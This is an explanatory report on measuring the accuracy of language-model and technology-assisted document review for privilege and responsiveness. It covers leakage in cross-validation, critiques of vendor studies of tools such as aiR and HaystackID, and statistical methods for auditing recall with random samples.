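The cross-validation scores are also poor forecasts because the researchers split the records by paragraph, so one paragraph of a memo could be in the training set and another in the test set. With this overlap, known as leakage, a classifier that had learned the memo's names and vocabulary from the first paragraph had an advantage on the second that it would not have on a new memo.

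Branting and colleagues trained their sentence classifiers on K1, K2 and K3 and tested them on Rice's batch. They then tested on each of those three Kagan batches after training on the other two. They also ran tenfold cross-validation on all the sentences, ignoring the boundaries between documents and batches. Because training is partly random, they repeated each test 18 times for BERT and 30 times for the other classifiers. BERT had the highest Matthews correlation in all five tests.

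Larooij and Graus object that the pooled test can train a classifier on the same custodian's sentences that it is then tested on. They therefore also compare recall on K2, the hardest batch:

| | Recall, pooled sentences | Recall, K2 held out |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| SVM | 0.59 | 0.42 |

When K2 was held out, BERT missed about 177 of the 411 deliberative sentences in K2. K2 is probably harder, and leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because K1 was also held out and the best recall on it was 0.78, higher than any pooled figure.

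Holding out K2 also answers only part of the objection. No document is split between training and test data, but the training sentences still came from Kagan's files, and all three batches contain files on drug policy. Only the test on Rice's batch used a new custodian. Branting and colleagues report that BERT's balanced accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.80 in every test. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of non-deliberative sentences the classifier passed, so it can fall in this range despite the weak result on K2. With a recall of 0.57, a classifier can reach 0.72 by passing 87% of the non-deliberative sentences.

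Nobody has reported how much the Clinton scores would fall if cross-validation kept documents whole, and results from other fields vary widely. In *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026), ignoring document boundaries inflated scores by 15 to 37 percentage points, most for classifiers that could memorise details of a document. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), on sorting purchases into categories, the inflation was 0.8 to 8.6 points for classifiers that learn from words. Grouping identical items in that study still left near-duplicates in both the training and test data. Email has the same problem, because replies quote earlier messages and drafts differ by a few words.

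### What changes with a prompted language model

A prompted model needs no training set, so it can't learn a memo's vocabulary from neighbouring paragraphs used for training. All three of the older classifiers in Larooij and Graus's comparison on pooled sentences could benefit from this leakage, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the language models. On K2, the best prompts found more than three-quarters of the deliberative sentences, while BERT found 57%.

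People still fit the prompt to particular records. Larooij and Graus took the examples in their prompts from other batches, but the examples for a sentence in K1 could come from K2 or K3, which contain the same official's files. They also chose each model's best prompt by its results on the test sentences. A fairer test would be to choose a prompt using Kagan's sentences and score it on Rice's batch, for which they give no separate result. That batch has 210 deliberative sentences, so a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about five points, or more because sentences from the same document tend to be similar.

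Even that test would cover only two officials from one White House office, and a high score might show only that the model interprets the privilege as the corpus's few annotators did. A similar problem arises in litigation, where Cormack and Grossman point out that the prompt writer, the junior reviewers and the expert who scores the results may all disagree about what is responsive. The prompt writer is then in effect another reviewer, and the score depends partly on how closely they agree with the expert.

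Another problem with public records is that a model may have been trained on them. The Clinton records are online, and researchers have also posted the paragraph labels, the sentence labels and ChatGPT's answers. No study has shown that Qwen3.5 9B or Gemini 2.5 Flash memorised any of this, but nobody appears to have ruled it out. A model could benefit even if the labels were not in its training data. If that data showed which Clinton proposals later became law, it could help the model identify what was still undecided in 1997. The model would have no such help with an agency's unpublished files. Cormack and Grossman similarly note that the opioid litigation attracted so much press coverage that results from it may not apply to an obscure case. An office should therefore run its final test on records that have never been public, using a system cleared to hold them.

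### Holding out custodians and topics

1. Group the records before cutting them into passages. Keep each email thread together with its attachments, drafts and near-copies, including copies in other officials' files. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of how to identify the authors of Romanian texts, used this order, assigning each source text to training or test before dividing it into fragments.

2. Set aside all the files of several custodians, chosen for their different jobs, and all the files on several topics. Choose the prompt, examples and any cutoff using only the rest. Ten custodians with 20 exempt passages each reveal more about the next custodian than one with 200.

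3. Make sure the held-out records include familiar topics from new custodians and new topics from familiar custodians, as well as records where both are new. Comparing the three helps to separate the effects that the Clinton experiments mixed together.

4. Run the model once on the held-out passages and score its output separately against each of the two lawyers who labelled them. Since the records and the model's answers are identical, any difference between the scores comes from the reviewers.

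5. Report every custodian and topic separately, with its prevalence. Beside each F1, give the score from flagging everything except headers and signatures. An average can hide one official whose exempt passages the model mostly misses.

6. Don't use the held-out results to improve the prompt and then report the improved score on the same records. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, recommends locking the test set and obtaining a fresh one once anybody has reused it.

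The US State Department's declassification work shows how easy it is to break the last rule. The department trained its software on human decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 to 1997, according to its *State AI Pilot Results June 24 2024* (2024). Cables have a uniform structure, so success with them is little evidence that the software would work on email. The American Historical Association reports that staff reviewed a sample of the 1998 cables by hand in March 2023, and that experts used the results to retrain the software for new topics and changed sensitivities. Retraining was sensible for a new year of records, but the software then assessed all 121,536 cables, including the sample, and the association describes the software's results on the sample as an easy check. If the experts used the whole sample for retraining, the check mainly shows that the software could reproduce decisions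 it had already learned from. A proper test would have used a second sample that was kept out of the retraining.

### Retesting after a model update

The office should repeat the test when it revises the prompt, changes its scanning software or adopts a new version of the model, even if the provider calls the model change minor. It should first run the old and new versions twice each on its reference set to learn how many labels change by chance. It should also compare several prompts again before choosing one, then make the final comparison on records that played no part in that choice.

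Suppose those records contain 200 exempt passages, of which the old version found 160. The new version finds 24 that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one found, so recall rises from 80% to 87%. Only the 34 passages on which the versions differ affect the comparison, and the margin of error on the gain is roughly:

1.96 × √34 / 200 = 5.7 percentage points

The gain is therefore probably real, though it could be from about 1 to 13 points. A lawyer should still read the 10 passages that the old version caught and the new one missed. If eight of them come from one official, or concern talking points, the office may need to keep the old version for those records or have a person read them. The office should also run the same comparison on the non-exempt passages, because a new version can raise recall just by flagging more passages.

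## Judging the error rates reported for litigation review

An office that can't yet test a model on its own records may have to start from published figures. Most of these come from litigation and concern responsiveness, and most of their publishers sell review software or services. Each figure depends on the collection, who labelled it and which documents the researchers left out, so two studies may report similar percentages under very different conditions.

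### aiR on a regulator's subpoena

In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues tested aiR for Review, Relativity's generative AI product, on responsiveness review. They used documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. All four work at Redgrave, a law firm that specialises in electronic discovery and has used such tools for its clients. They understood that aiR was running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, so the results describe a product well behind today's.

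They gave aiR nearly the same instructions as the original attorneys had received. After each of two trial runs on 50 documents, they revised the prompt because aiR was treating certain industry terms as signs of responsiveness. They then ran it on 1,600 emails, attachments and similar files:

| aiR's label | Documents | Truly responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
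| Not responsive | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

If only the documents in the first row count as flagged, recall is 469 / 559 = 83.9% and precision is 469 / 554 = 84.7%. Counting the borderline documents as flagged too raises recall to 96.2% and lowers precision to 58.4%.

An excerpt released before publication reported 89% recall and 85% precision. The final article, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026), reports 83.9% and 84.7% and includes the underlying counts, so its figures are the better ones to use. Neither version explains the difference, but a change in the reference labels likely caused it. For the final article, the two attorneys who had led the original review reread all 1,600 documents. The results table still has a row for responsive documents "identified in conflict review",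 now marked not applicable, which suggests that the earlier figures came from rereading only the documents on which aiR and the original attorneys disagreed.

Such a check overlooks any responsive document that both the model and the original attorneys marked as not responsive. Suppose a collection has 100 responsive documents, of which the model finds 84, and the attorneys also missed 6 of the other 16. Nobody rereads those 6, so the model appears to have found 84 of 94, or 89%. Rereading every document would lower its measured recall to 84%. These numbers are invented, but a correction like this could explain why recall fell by five points here while precision stayed almost unchanged.

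The final labels have weaknesses too. The two attorneys divided the documents between them, so only one person reread each document and nobody could measure how often the two agreed. They were told not to defer to aiR or to the earlier labels, which is a weaker safeguard than not showing them those labels. Keeling and colleagues write that aiR found responsive documents about as well as the original attorneys did, but their results table gives no recall or precision for those attorneys.

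Results were mixed for issue codes, which record the request or topic a document relates to. The researchers tested ten codes on the same 1,600 documents. aiR and the original attorneys disagreed about at least one code on 380 documents. The lead attorneys sided entirely with aiR on 167 of these, entirely with the original attorneys on 126, and partly with each on the rest.

The article reports recall and precision for three of the ten issues, but some of the printed percentages don't match the counts beside them. For Issue 3 it seems to have swapped recall and precision, and for Issue 8 the counts give a recall of 82%, not 75%. The counts also allow a comparison with the original attorneys:

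| | Issue 1 | Issue 3 | Issue 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiR, recall | 17/17 (100%) | 64/72 (89%) | 50/61 (82%) |
| aiR, precision | 17/93 (18%) | 64/100 (64%) | 50/50 (100%) |
| Attorneys, recall | 15/17 (88%) | 60/72 (83%) | 58/61 (95%) |
| Attorneys, precision | 15/27 (56%) | 60/90 (67%) | 58/101 (57%) |

The lead attorneys checked only disagreements this time, so all the recall figures may be too high. At least a third of the original attorneys' codes on each of these issues were wrong, so their coding was not a reliable standard either. aiR did about as well as they did on Issue 3 and made no false flags on Issue 8. It failed on Issue 1 because the request covered only 2023 and aiR did not have the documents' dates, so it also flagged documents from other years. A date filter would have removed many of those.

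aiR also did poorly where the meaning depended on layout. Issue 5 mostly concerned spreadsheets and charts, and aiR applied the code to only 13 of the 57 documents that the attorneys had given it. The researchers abandoned issue coding on the company's workpapers after trying a sample of 50. The export had separated each workpaper from the cover page that explained it, and the extracted text did not show which boxes in a checklist someone had ticked.

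### aiR compared with a TAR review

Keeling and colleagues compared aiR's recall with the 70% to 75% that lawyers commonly accept from technology-assisted review (TAR). That range is a threshold for an acceptable result, so the comparison can't show how TAR would have done on the same documents. In June 2026, Keeling and other Redgrave lawyers announced a direct comparison in the article *Better Than TAR. Nearly Expert*. The study, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*, used the 45,004 opioid documents that Cormack and Grossman later reanalysed. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) also describes the study.

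The researchers chose a hard definition of responsiveness. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document had to contain evidence that someone had complied with federal requirements, violated them or recklessly disregarded them. Mentioning opioids or sales was not enough. One lawyer prepared and ran aiR. Separately, 24 reviewers from Cimplifi, a review company, worked with Relativity's active-learning software, a form of TAR that learns from each decision. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result, and found 73 responsive. Keeling reports the first four rows of this table, and the F-scores can be calculated from them.

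| | aiR | Reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Elusion rate | 1% | 3% |
| Hours of work | 18 | 1,123 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| F2 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

With only 73 responsive documents, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 78% to 93% for aiR and from about 53% to 74% for the reviewers. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. aiR also has the higher F2, but the reviewers have the higher F1.

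The saving in hours is less clear than it looks. These figures imply that aiR flagged about 22% of the collection, or 9,900 documents, of which some 7,000 were not responsive. A lawyer would have had to read 550 documents an hour to finish all 9,900 in the 18 hours, so the total must leave out most of that reading. A party that wanted people to check the flagged documents before production would have to add that time.

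The expert's labels were not stable either. After the blind review, the researchers showed the expert aiR's reasons for 151 documents that aiR had flagged and the expert had not, and the expert changed 10 of them to responsive. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR*, a critique of the full study, that if the new labels are right, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. The new labels may be wrong, since no second expert checked whether aiR's reasons were correct or only persuasive. Nobody rechecked the documents that the expert had called responsive, so the exercise could only improve aiR's results. Under the new labels, aiR's recall rises slightly, to 89%, and the reviewers' recall is between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the 10 they had flagged.

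The study's most useful result may be that TAR's usual quality check overstated how much of the responsive material the review team had found. The team sampled the documents it had set aside and estimated that it had found 100%. The expert sampled the whole collection and estimated 64%. Cameron explains that when a reviewer wrongly marked a responsive document as not responsive, the usual check could not detect the mistake, and the software learned from it.

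Much of the difference between 88% and 64% may therefore come from the reviewers rather than the kind of software. Cameron notes that the study attributes the 64% to this team and set-up, not to active learning in general. Cormack and Grossman's conventional classifier roughly matched aiR on these documents, which supports this explanation. The study is good evidence that aiR had higher recall than one ordinary managed review, but only weak evidence that language models outperform TAR.

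Relativity sells both of the tools compared, and Keeling's summary appears on its blog. It also distributes the study through *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, a page that describes the work as independent. Cimplifi describes itself as a neutral participant, and its reviewers did not know they were part of a study, but the company also sells AI-assisted review. However, Cameron reports that the researchers counted close calls against Relativity's aiR.

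### HaystackID's 26,000 documents and DecoverAI's 100

HaystackID's *Identifying the “Strike Zone” for Generative AI-Based Document Review* (2025) describes a test of a tool from eDiscovery AI, HaystackID's partner in a product that HaystackID sells. The case study doesn't name the model, and the tests seem to date from 2024. HaystackID took about 30,000 documents from a finished matter and removed about 4,000 that the tool handled badly, including very long files, tables of numbers and automated logs. Staff improved the prompts over three runs on 500 documents drawn from the remaining 26,000 or so, then ran the final version on that larger set.

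Recall hardly changed, from 91.8% on the 500 documents to 90.9% on the full set, but precision fell from 86.8% to 69.9%. Most of this drop came from lower prevalence, since 59.5% of the documents in the smaller set were responsive, compared with 40.3% in the full set. The published figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged about 21% of the non-responsive documents among the 500. At the same rate, the lower prevalence alone would have reduced precision to about 75%. The other five points came from a higher rate of false flags in the full set, about 26%, perhaps because staff had fitted the prompts to the 500 documents.

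HaystackID used the original reviewers' labels as the reference and chose to disregard their errors. If those reviewers had missed a responsive document, the scoring treated the tool as wrong for flagging it and right for missing it. The published precision could therefore be too low and the recall too high.

The company also measured variation between runs and the effect of a model update, which vendors seldom report. Across five identical runs on the 500 documents, recall had a standard deviation of about one point. A newer version of the model lowered recall by six points and raised precision by six, so a customer who cared most about missed documents would have been worse off after the update.

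In June 2026 DecoverAI, another review company, tested nine models inside its own product on 100 documents, 27 of them responsive. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus had the highest F1, 0.868. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the most expensive of the nine, came eighth with 0.760. DecoverAI concluded that buyers of the most expensive model were paying for the brand, and that the design of the review system matters more than the model. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* points out that DecoverAI sells such a system and tested no other, so the results can't support the second claim.

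They are also too few to support the first. The scores imply that Qwen found 23 of the 27 responsive documents and Claude Opus found 19:

| | Responsive documents found | Recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 23 of 27 | 85% | 68% to 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 of 27 | 70% | 52% to 84% |

Since both models labelled the same documents, overlapping intervals don't settle whether one model is better. A stricter comparison uses only the documents that one model found and the other missed. In the best case for Qwen, it found everything Claude Opus found and four more. If the two models were equally good, one of them would still find all four of those documents one time in eight, which is the chance of four coins landing the same way up. In any other case, the evidence for a difference is weaker.

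A test of 100 documents can reveal only large differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 26 of the 27 responsive documents but also wrongly flagged 32 of the 73 nonresponsive ones, while Qwen wrongly flagged 3. The difference in wrongly flagged documents is far too large to be due to chance, but it comes from a single run with one set of instructions.

### Privilege

A good responsiveness score is weak evidence that a tool will label privilege well, because privilege depends more often on facts outside the text. The version of aiR in the subpoena study considered each document's text without its metadata or the email it was attached to, an omission that would matter much more in a privilege review.

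Privileged documents are also relatively rare. The review that Gronvall and colleagues studied had 8.7 million documents, of which 6.2% were privileged. Suppose a tool labelled privilege in that review with the error rates that aiR had on the subpoena documents, finding 84% of the privileged documents and wrongly flagging 8% of the rest. Only about 40% of its flags would be correct, and it would miss about 86,000 privileged documents.

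The Arnold & Porter lawyer who used aiR for Privilege in an antitrust case writes in a post that TAR has been less effective for privilege than for responsiveness, and that many lawyers still have people read every document. aiR cost about 75% less than the estimated price of a full review by contract attorneys. But Relativity charges for each document, and it designed the tool to favour recall, so lawyers had to check many of its flags. They used its categories to decide where to look and made little use of its written reasons. The post gives no recall or precision, so a reader can't tell whether aiR missed more privileged documents than contract attorneys would have.

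Lighthouse's *From Data to Decisions, AI is Improving Accuracy for eDiscovery* describes a government investigation of a healthcare company in which search terms had picked out 250,000 potentially privileged documents. Lighthouse's classifier rated 145,000 of them unlikely to be privileged. Attorneys read a sample, agreed with the classifier and removed all 145,000 from privilege review. The paper doesn't give the size of the sample. If 0.5% of the removed documents were privileged, that would be 725 documents, and the search terms may have missed others. Lighthouse also reports that its generative AI wrote privilege-log entries 12% more accurately than contract reviewers did, but that figure measures how well an entry explains a privilege claim, not whether the claim is right.

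DecoverAI's paper has privilege in its title but reports tests only of responsiveness, and the company says it is preparing a privilege test. Percipient, a legal services provider, tested ten model variants on a 78-document task that included privilege coding. Nine scored within eight points of one another overall, but ComplexDiscovery notes that Percipient published no separate precision or recall for privilege.

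Vendors are announcing new products without error rates. On 30 November 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced legal tools for Quick, its AI workspace for businesses, and told reporters that the tools could support privilege assessment, with attorneys making the final decision. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures*, found no error rate in AWS's announcement or in the one from Epiq, a review company whose platforms connect to Quick. Robinson's publication, ComplexDiscovery, discloses that its founder is chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which competes with Epiq.

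### Questions to ask about a published rate

Precision and F-scores are hard to compare across collections unless you know each collection's prevalence, the share of its documents that are responsive. The last column of this table shows the share of non-responsive documents that each tool or team wrongly flagged, which doesn't change merely because responsive documents are rarer. The published figures are enough to calculate this share.

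| Test | Prevalence | Recall | Precision | Non-responsive documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena, aiR | 35% | 84% | 85% | 8% |
| Subpoena, aiR with borderline | 35% | 96% | 58% | 37% |
| Opioid archive, aiR | 7% | 88% | 29% | 17% |
| Opioid archive, reviewers | 7% | 64% | 39% | 8% |
| HaystackID, 500 documents | 60% | 92% | 87% | 21% |
| HaystackID, 26,000 documents | 40% | 91% | 70% | 26% |
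| DecoverAI, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 27% | 85% | 88% | 4% |

HaystackID's tool was more than twice as precise on its larger set as aiR was on the opioid archive, although it wrongly flagged a larger share of the non-responsive documents. aiR's precision fell from 85% on the subpoena documents to 29% on the opioid archive. Even if its error rates had stayed the same, the lower prevalence of responsive documents would have reduced its precision to about 45%.

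The same question applies to elusion rates. Ahmadia and colleagues, in the same issue of the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, warn that an elusion rate of 3% can accompany a recall of 55%, 75% or 95%. The reviewers in the opioid study had an elusion rate of 3%, yet they missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

In a case study with a large law firm, DISCO, another software company, advertises a recall of 89% and a precision of 99.5%. That precision means the people who checked the tool disagreed with it on only one in 200 of the documents it flagged. This is far closer agreement than Roitblat and colleagues found between two experienced teams. Some collections are much easier to label than theirs, but a buyer should ask who DISCO's checkers were and whether they labelled the documents without seeing the tool's labels.

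The number of responsive documents the checkers had to find also matters. Syllo, which sells a review system built on AI agents, reports an average estimated recall of 97.8% over ten reviews and an estimate of 100% in more than four of them. An estimate of 100% means the checkers found no missed responsive documents in their sample. The reviewers in the opioid study got the same estimate from their own check.

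A buyer should ask who chose the cutoff, and whether anyone adjusted it or the prompt after seeing results on the test documents. HaystackID published both of its results, but a company that published only the precision from the 500 tuning documents would have overstated it by 17 points. The choice of cutoff can have as large an effect. *Beyond the Bar* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) reported 96% recall and 60% precision in a live matter, where GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were prompted with the kind of protocol that lawyers write for human reviewers. aiR scored almost exactly the same on the subpoena documents when borderline documents counted as responsive, and 84% and 85% when they did not.

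A recall figure doesn't cover responsive documents that were excluded before the test. Keeling and colleagues removed about 6% of the files because they had no text, or too little or too much of it. HaystackID removed about 13%. If 10% of the responsive documents in HaystackID's matter were in the excluded files and nobody reviewed them, a recall of 91% would fall to about 82% for the whole matter. Files that fail during the run raise the same problem on a smaller scale. aiR returned errors on 16 of the subpoena documents, 9 of which were responsive. Keeling and colleagues counted those 9 as misses, but a vendor could have dropped them and reported a recall of 85.3% instead of 83.9%.

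## Auditing the labels on a live collection

Even when a vendor reports good figures, an office still has to find out how often the model was wrong on the collection under review. Nobody has time to label every document by hand, so the office estimates the error rate from random samples that experts label. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 documents for privilege, flagging 8,000 and passing 92,000. An audit could then run as follows.

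1. Freeze the prompt and the model version, because the results apply only to that configuration. Before drawing any documents, write down the recall that the review has to reach, and whether the estimate or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach it.

2. Draw random samples from both piles, here 400 of the flagged documents and 1,500 of the rest. Leave out anything that somebody used to tune the prompt. Files that the model couldn't process belong with the rest, since nothing has flagged them.

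3. Shuffle the two samples together and have experts label them without seeing the model's answers. A reviewer who knows that a batch came from the unflagged pile will expect to find nothing in it.

4. Estimate the errors. Suppose the experts find that 300 of the 400 flagged documents are privileged, and 6 of the 1,500 others:

   Privileged documents found: 300 / 400 × 8,000 = 6,000

   Privileged documents missed: 6 / 1,500 × 92,000 = 368

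   Recall: 6,000 / (6,000 + 368) = 94%

5. Compare the result with the target. If the review falls short, change the prompt or have people read more documents, then repeat the audit on new samples. If it passes, read the six missed documents anyway. They may share a sender or a file type that the office can search for.

### How far off the estimate could be

The figure of 368 missed documents is based on six found in a sample of 1,500, and another random sample of the same size could easily have contained three or nine. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%, or roughly 135 to 800 missed documents. If precision is exactly 75%, recall is therefore between about 88% and 98%. Precision is also uncertain, by about four percentage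 points either way, but allowing for that hardly changes the range for recall.

The choice of formula can decide whether a review passes. The commonly used normal approximation assumes that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. Here it gives a recall interval of 90% to 99%, which just meets a target of 90% for the lower end, while the interval above misses it. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested such formulas on simulated searches modelled on large legal cases. The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. Webber recommends estimating which numbers of privileged documents in each pile are plausible given the samples, then simulating recall from those numbers. In this example, that method gives roughly 89% to 98%.

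If the experts had found no missed documents in the 1,500, the estimated recall would have been 100%, but at 95% confidence the true recall could still have been as low as 97%. Under the "Rule of Three", a random sample of *n* documents with no misses gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. For 1,500 documents that is 0.2%, so the model could still have missed 184 documents. If the sample had been 300 documents with no misses, the model could have missed 920, and recall could have been as low as 87%.

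A small sample is also more likely to contain no misses. If the true rate is 0.4%, about 30% of 300-document samples will contain none, compared with about 0.25% of 1,500-document samples. Webber points out that people who audit their own work and report only the estimate therefore have a reason to keep the sample small.

Lawyers often hear that a sample of 385 documents gives a margin of error of five points. For recall, all 385 must be responsive documents, as Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. At the 6.4% prevalence estimated here, a random sample would need about 6,000 documents to contain 385 privileged ones.

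Another popular sample size is 2,399, which *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces to the number of documents needed to estimate elusion within two percentage points. Two percentage points of 92,000 documents is 1,840 documents. If elusion were 2.4% instead of 0.4%, recall would be 73%, so a plan that allows an error of that size would accept almost any result. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of implying that such margins apply to recall.

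It is more useful to plan around how many misses the experts are likely to find. If the office quadrupled its second sample to 6,000 and the experts found 24 misses, the interval for recall would narrow to about 92–96%.

The example splits its 1,900 documents between the piles in almost the 20:80 ratio that Webber found close to ideal for estimating recall. A random sample of 1,900 from the whole collection would estimate recall about as well. But it would include only about 150 flagged documents, so the margin of error on precision would be about seven percentage points instead of four.

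### Why low elusion can hide poor recall

The elusion rate in the example is 0.4%, and recall is good. Now suppose that privilege is rarer and the model flags only 800 of the 100,000 documents, again with 75% precision, so it finds 600 privileged documents. If elusion is still 0.4%, it has missed about 397 others, and recall is only 60%. The elusion rate is still low because it is a share of the 99,200 unflagged documents, nearly all of which have nothing to do with legal advice.

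Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which a review flags 8,500 of 500,000 documents. An early random sample suggested that about 2% of the collection, or 10,000 documents, is responsive. Experts then find 10 responsive documents in a sample of 1,500 unflagged documents. Elusion is 0.67%, but recall is about 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%.

The recall range is this wide partly because they treat the total of 10,000 as known, although it is an estimate, and never sample the flagged pile. The other figures imply that about 79% of that pile is responsive. If experts had sampled it and found that rate, the same ten misses would have given a range of about 53% to 80%.

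Sampling only the unflagged pile also misses documents that reviewers wrongly clear, as happened in the opioid study. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from an association of e-discovery specialists, recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have coded as responsive and as non-responsive. Suppose that in the privilege example reviewers check all 8,000 flags and wrongly clear 300 of the 6,000 privileged documents. The elusion rate among the unflagged documents is still 0.4%, but the review has found only 5,700 of 6,368 privileged documents, so its recall falls to about 90%.

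### Sampling more from risky groups

An office may know before the audit where the model is most likely to have missed something. Suppose 7,000 of the 92,000 unflagged documents have a lawyer among the senders or recipients. A random sample of 1,500 would include only about 114 of them. The office could instead draw 500 documents from this group and 1,000 from the other 85,000. If the experts find 20 misses in the lawyers' group and one among the others, the estimate is:

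Lawyers' group: 20 / 500 × 7,000 = 280

Others: 1 / 1,000 × 85,000 = 85

Total missed: 365

The office has to scale up the misses in each group separately. If it pooled the 21 misses in 1,500 documents and applied that rate to the whole pile, it would estimate 1,288 misses, more than three times too many.

At these rates, the divided sample is as precise as a simple random sample of twice the size. The gain depends on the groups having very different error rates and on the office still sampling enough of the large group, where each miss in the sample represents 85 documents. Other groups worth sampling heavily are poorly scanned files, documents from new custodians and documents the model called borderline. Ahmadia and colleagues think a simple random sample is enough for most reviews and would divide it only for a specific reason. In a privilege review, the presence of lawyers will often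 be such a reason.

Experts can also search the unflagged documents for particular names or phrases. Any privileged documents they find this way are useful for fixing the prompt, but they don't belong in the estimate because they aren't a random sample.

### Mistakes by the experts

The calculation treats the experts' labels as correct, although experienced lawyers often disagree. Suppose the model actually missed 368 privileged documents, and the experts wrongly call one in 200 non-privileged documents privileged. In the unflagged pile, these errors add about 460 false misses and lower estimated recall from 94% to 88%. They have little effect in the flagged pile, which has only 2,000 non-privileged documents.

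If the experts overlook a fifth of the privileged documents in each pile, both counts shrink by a fifth and the estimate stays at 94%. But they may well overlook a larger share in the unflagged pile, since a document that gives the model few signs of privilege may give a person few signs too. If they recognise all the privileged documents that the model found but only half of those it missed, estimated recall rises to 97%.

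A second expert should therefore check the six apparent misses, which takes little time, and a random sample of the other 1,494 documents, because checking the six alone can raise the estimate but not lower it.

The same concern applies to a procedure that Ahmadia and colleagues recommend. After labelling the sample blind, the experts look at the documents on which they and the original review disagreed and may change their labels, and the team logs every change. This will catch real mistakes, but, as in the opioid study, every change favours the labels under test. If the experts withdrew three of the six misses in the example, estimated recall would rise from 94% to 97%. Seeing a model's answer can influence a person even when the answer is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product and film recommendations, lists this as a weakness of its own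 labels, because the labelling form displayed the model's verdict. An office that adds an unblinded pass should report recall before and after it.

### Defending the figures

Ahmadia and colleagues wrote their article to help lawyers defend figures like these in litigation. Three of the five work at Relativity. They write about responsiveness, but much of their advice also applies to privilege. They recommend that the team write a validation plan before the review starts. A page may be enough if it states which measures the team will use, how much uncertainty it will accept and what result would require more work. They reject a standard recall target such as 75% or 80% because the right level depends on the stakes and the cost.

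For generative AI, they recommend testing the prompt on about 1,000 random documents before running it on the whole collection. They also recommend a final test, since new documents may arrive and people may change labels in between. If the team used different methods on different parts of the collection, the final sample should cover all the parts together. The team should report every estimate with its interval, record how it drew the sample and who labelled it, and repeat the test after fixing a problem, but how much of this to disclose is a separate decision.

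They also suggest that parties may be wise not to commit to numbers in advance, and should leave room to revise any they do agree on. This protects a party whose documents prove unusually difficult, but a target that can change after a bad result gives the other side little assurance. An office auditing its own work doesn't have this reason to leave its target open.

Good statistics may not be enough to show that a review was adequate. In 2026, a mock judge at Legalweek, a legal technology conference, ruled that a generative AI review was defensible because of its recall and precision. Cristin Traylor, a Relativity director and co-author of the Ahmadia article, was one of the speakers. Cameron (2026), in *Comment*, objected to the judge's reliance on those numbers. One reason for caution is that recall counts every document equally, so a recall of 94% looks the same whether the missed documents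 are routine or include the general counsel's frank assessment of the case. The experts should therefore also record how damaging it would be to release each missed document.

### Counting model labels as if they were true

The audit also corrects the count of privileged documents. The model flagged 8,000 documents, but the samples suggest that about 6,400 are privileged. An office that reports the number of flags instead will usually get the count wrong, even with a fairly good model.

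Suppose 10% of an agency's records are exempt, and a model finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. The share it flags is:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%

If 10% of a department's records are exempt, a model that misses 20% of exempt records and wrongly flags 5% of non-exempt ones would flag 12.5% of the collection. The misses remove 2 percentage points and the false flags add 4.5, because there are nine times as many non-exempt records. In a department where 2% of records are exempt, the same model would flag 6.5%. The first department's rate of exempt records is five times the second's but would appear to be only about twice as high.

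The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, reverses this arithmetic. If *p* is the share that the model flags, *r* its recall and *f* the share of non-exempt records it wrongly flags, then:

True share = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula when one model grades another's answers, and adds a confidence interval for cases where *r* and *f* are estimates.

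Small errors in those estimates matter. If the office thought the false-flag rate was 8% instead of 5%, the corrected share would be about 6% instead of 10%. The problem gets worse as *r* and *f* move closer together, because the formula then divides by a small number. The formula can even produce negative rates. In the audit of recommendations, the false-flag rate for one collection was estimated from only three items, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. The formula also fails when a model flags nothing, because no correction can recover the missed items from a count of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of AI-agent conversations in which the checking model found no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

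Error rates from one set of records may not hold for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the language model Mistral Large grade biology answers by two other models. The difference *r* − *f* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In these tests, using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

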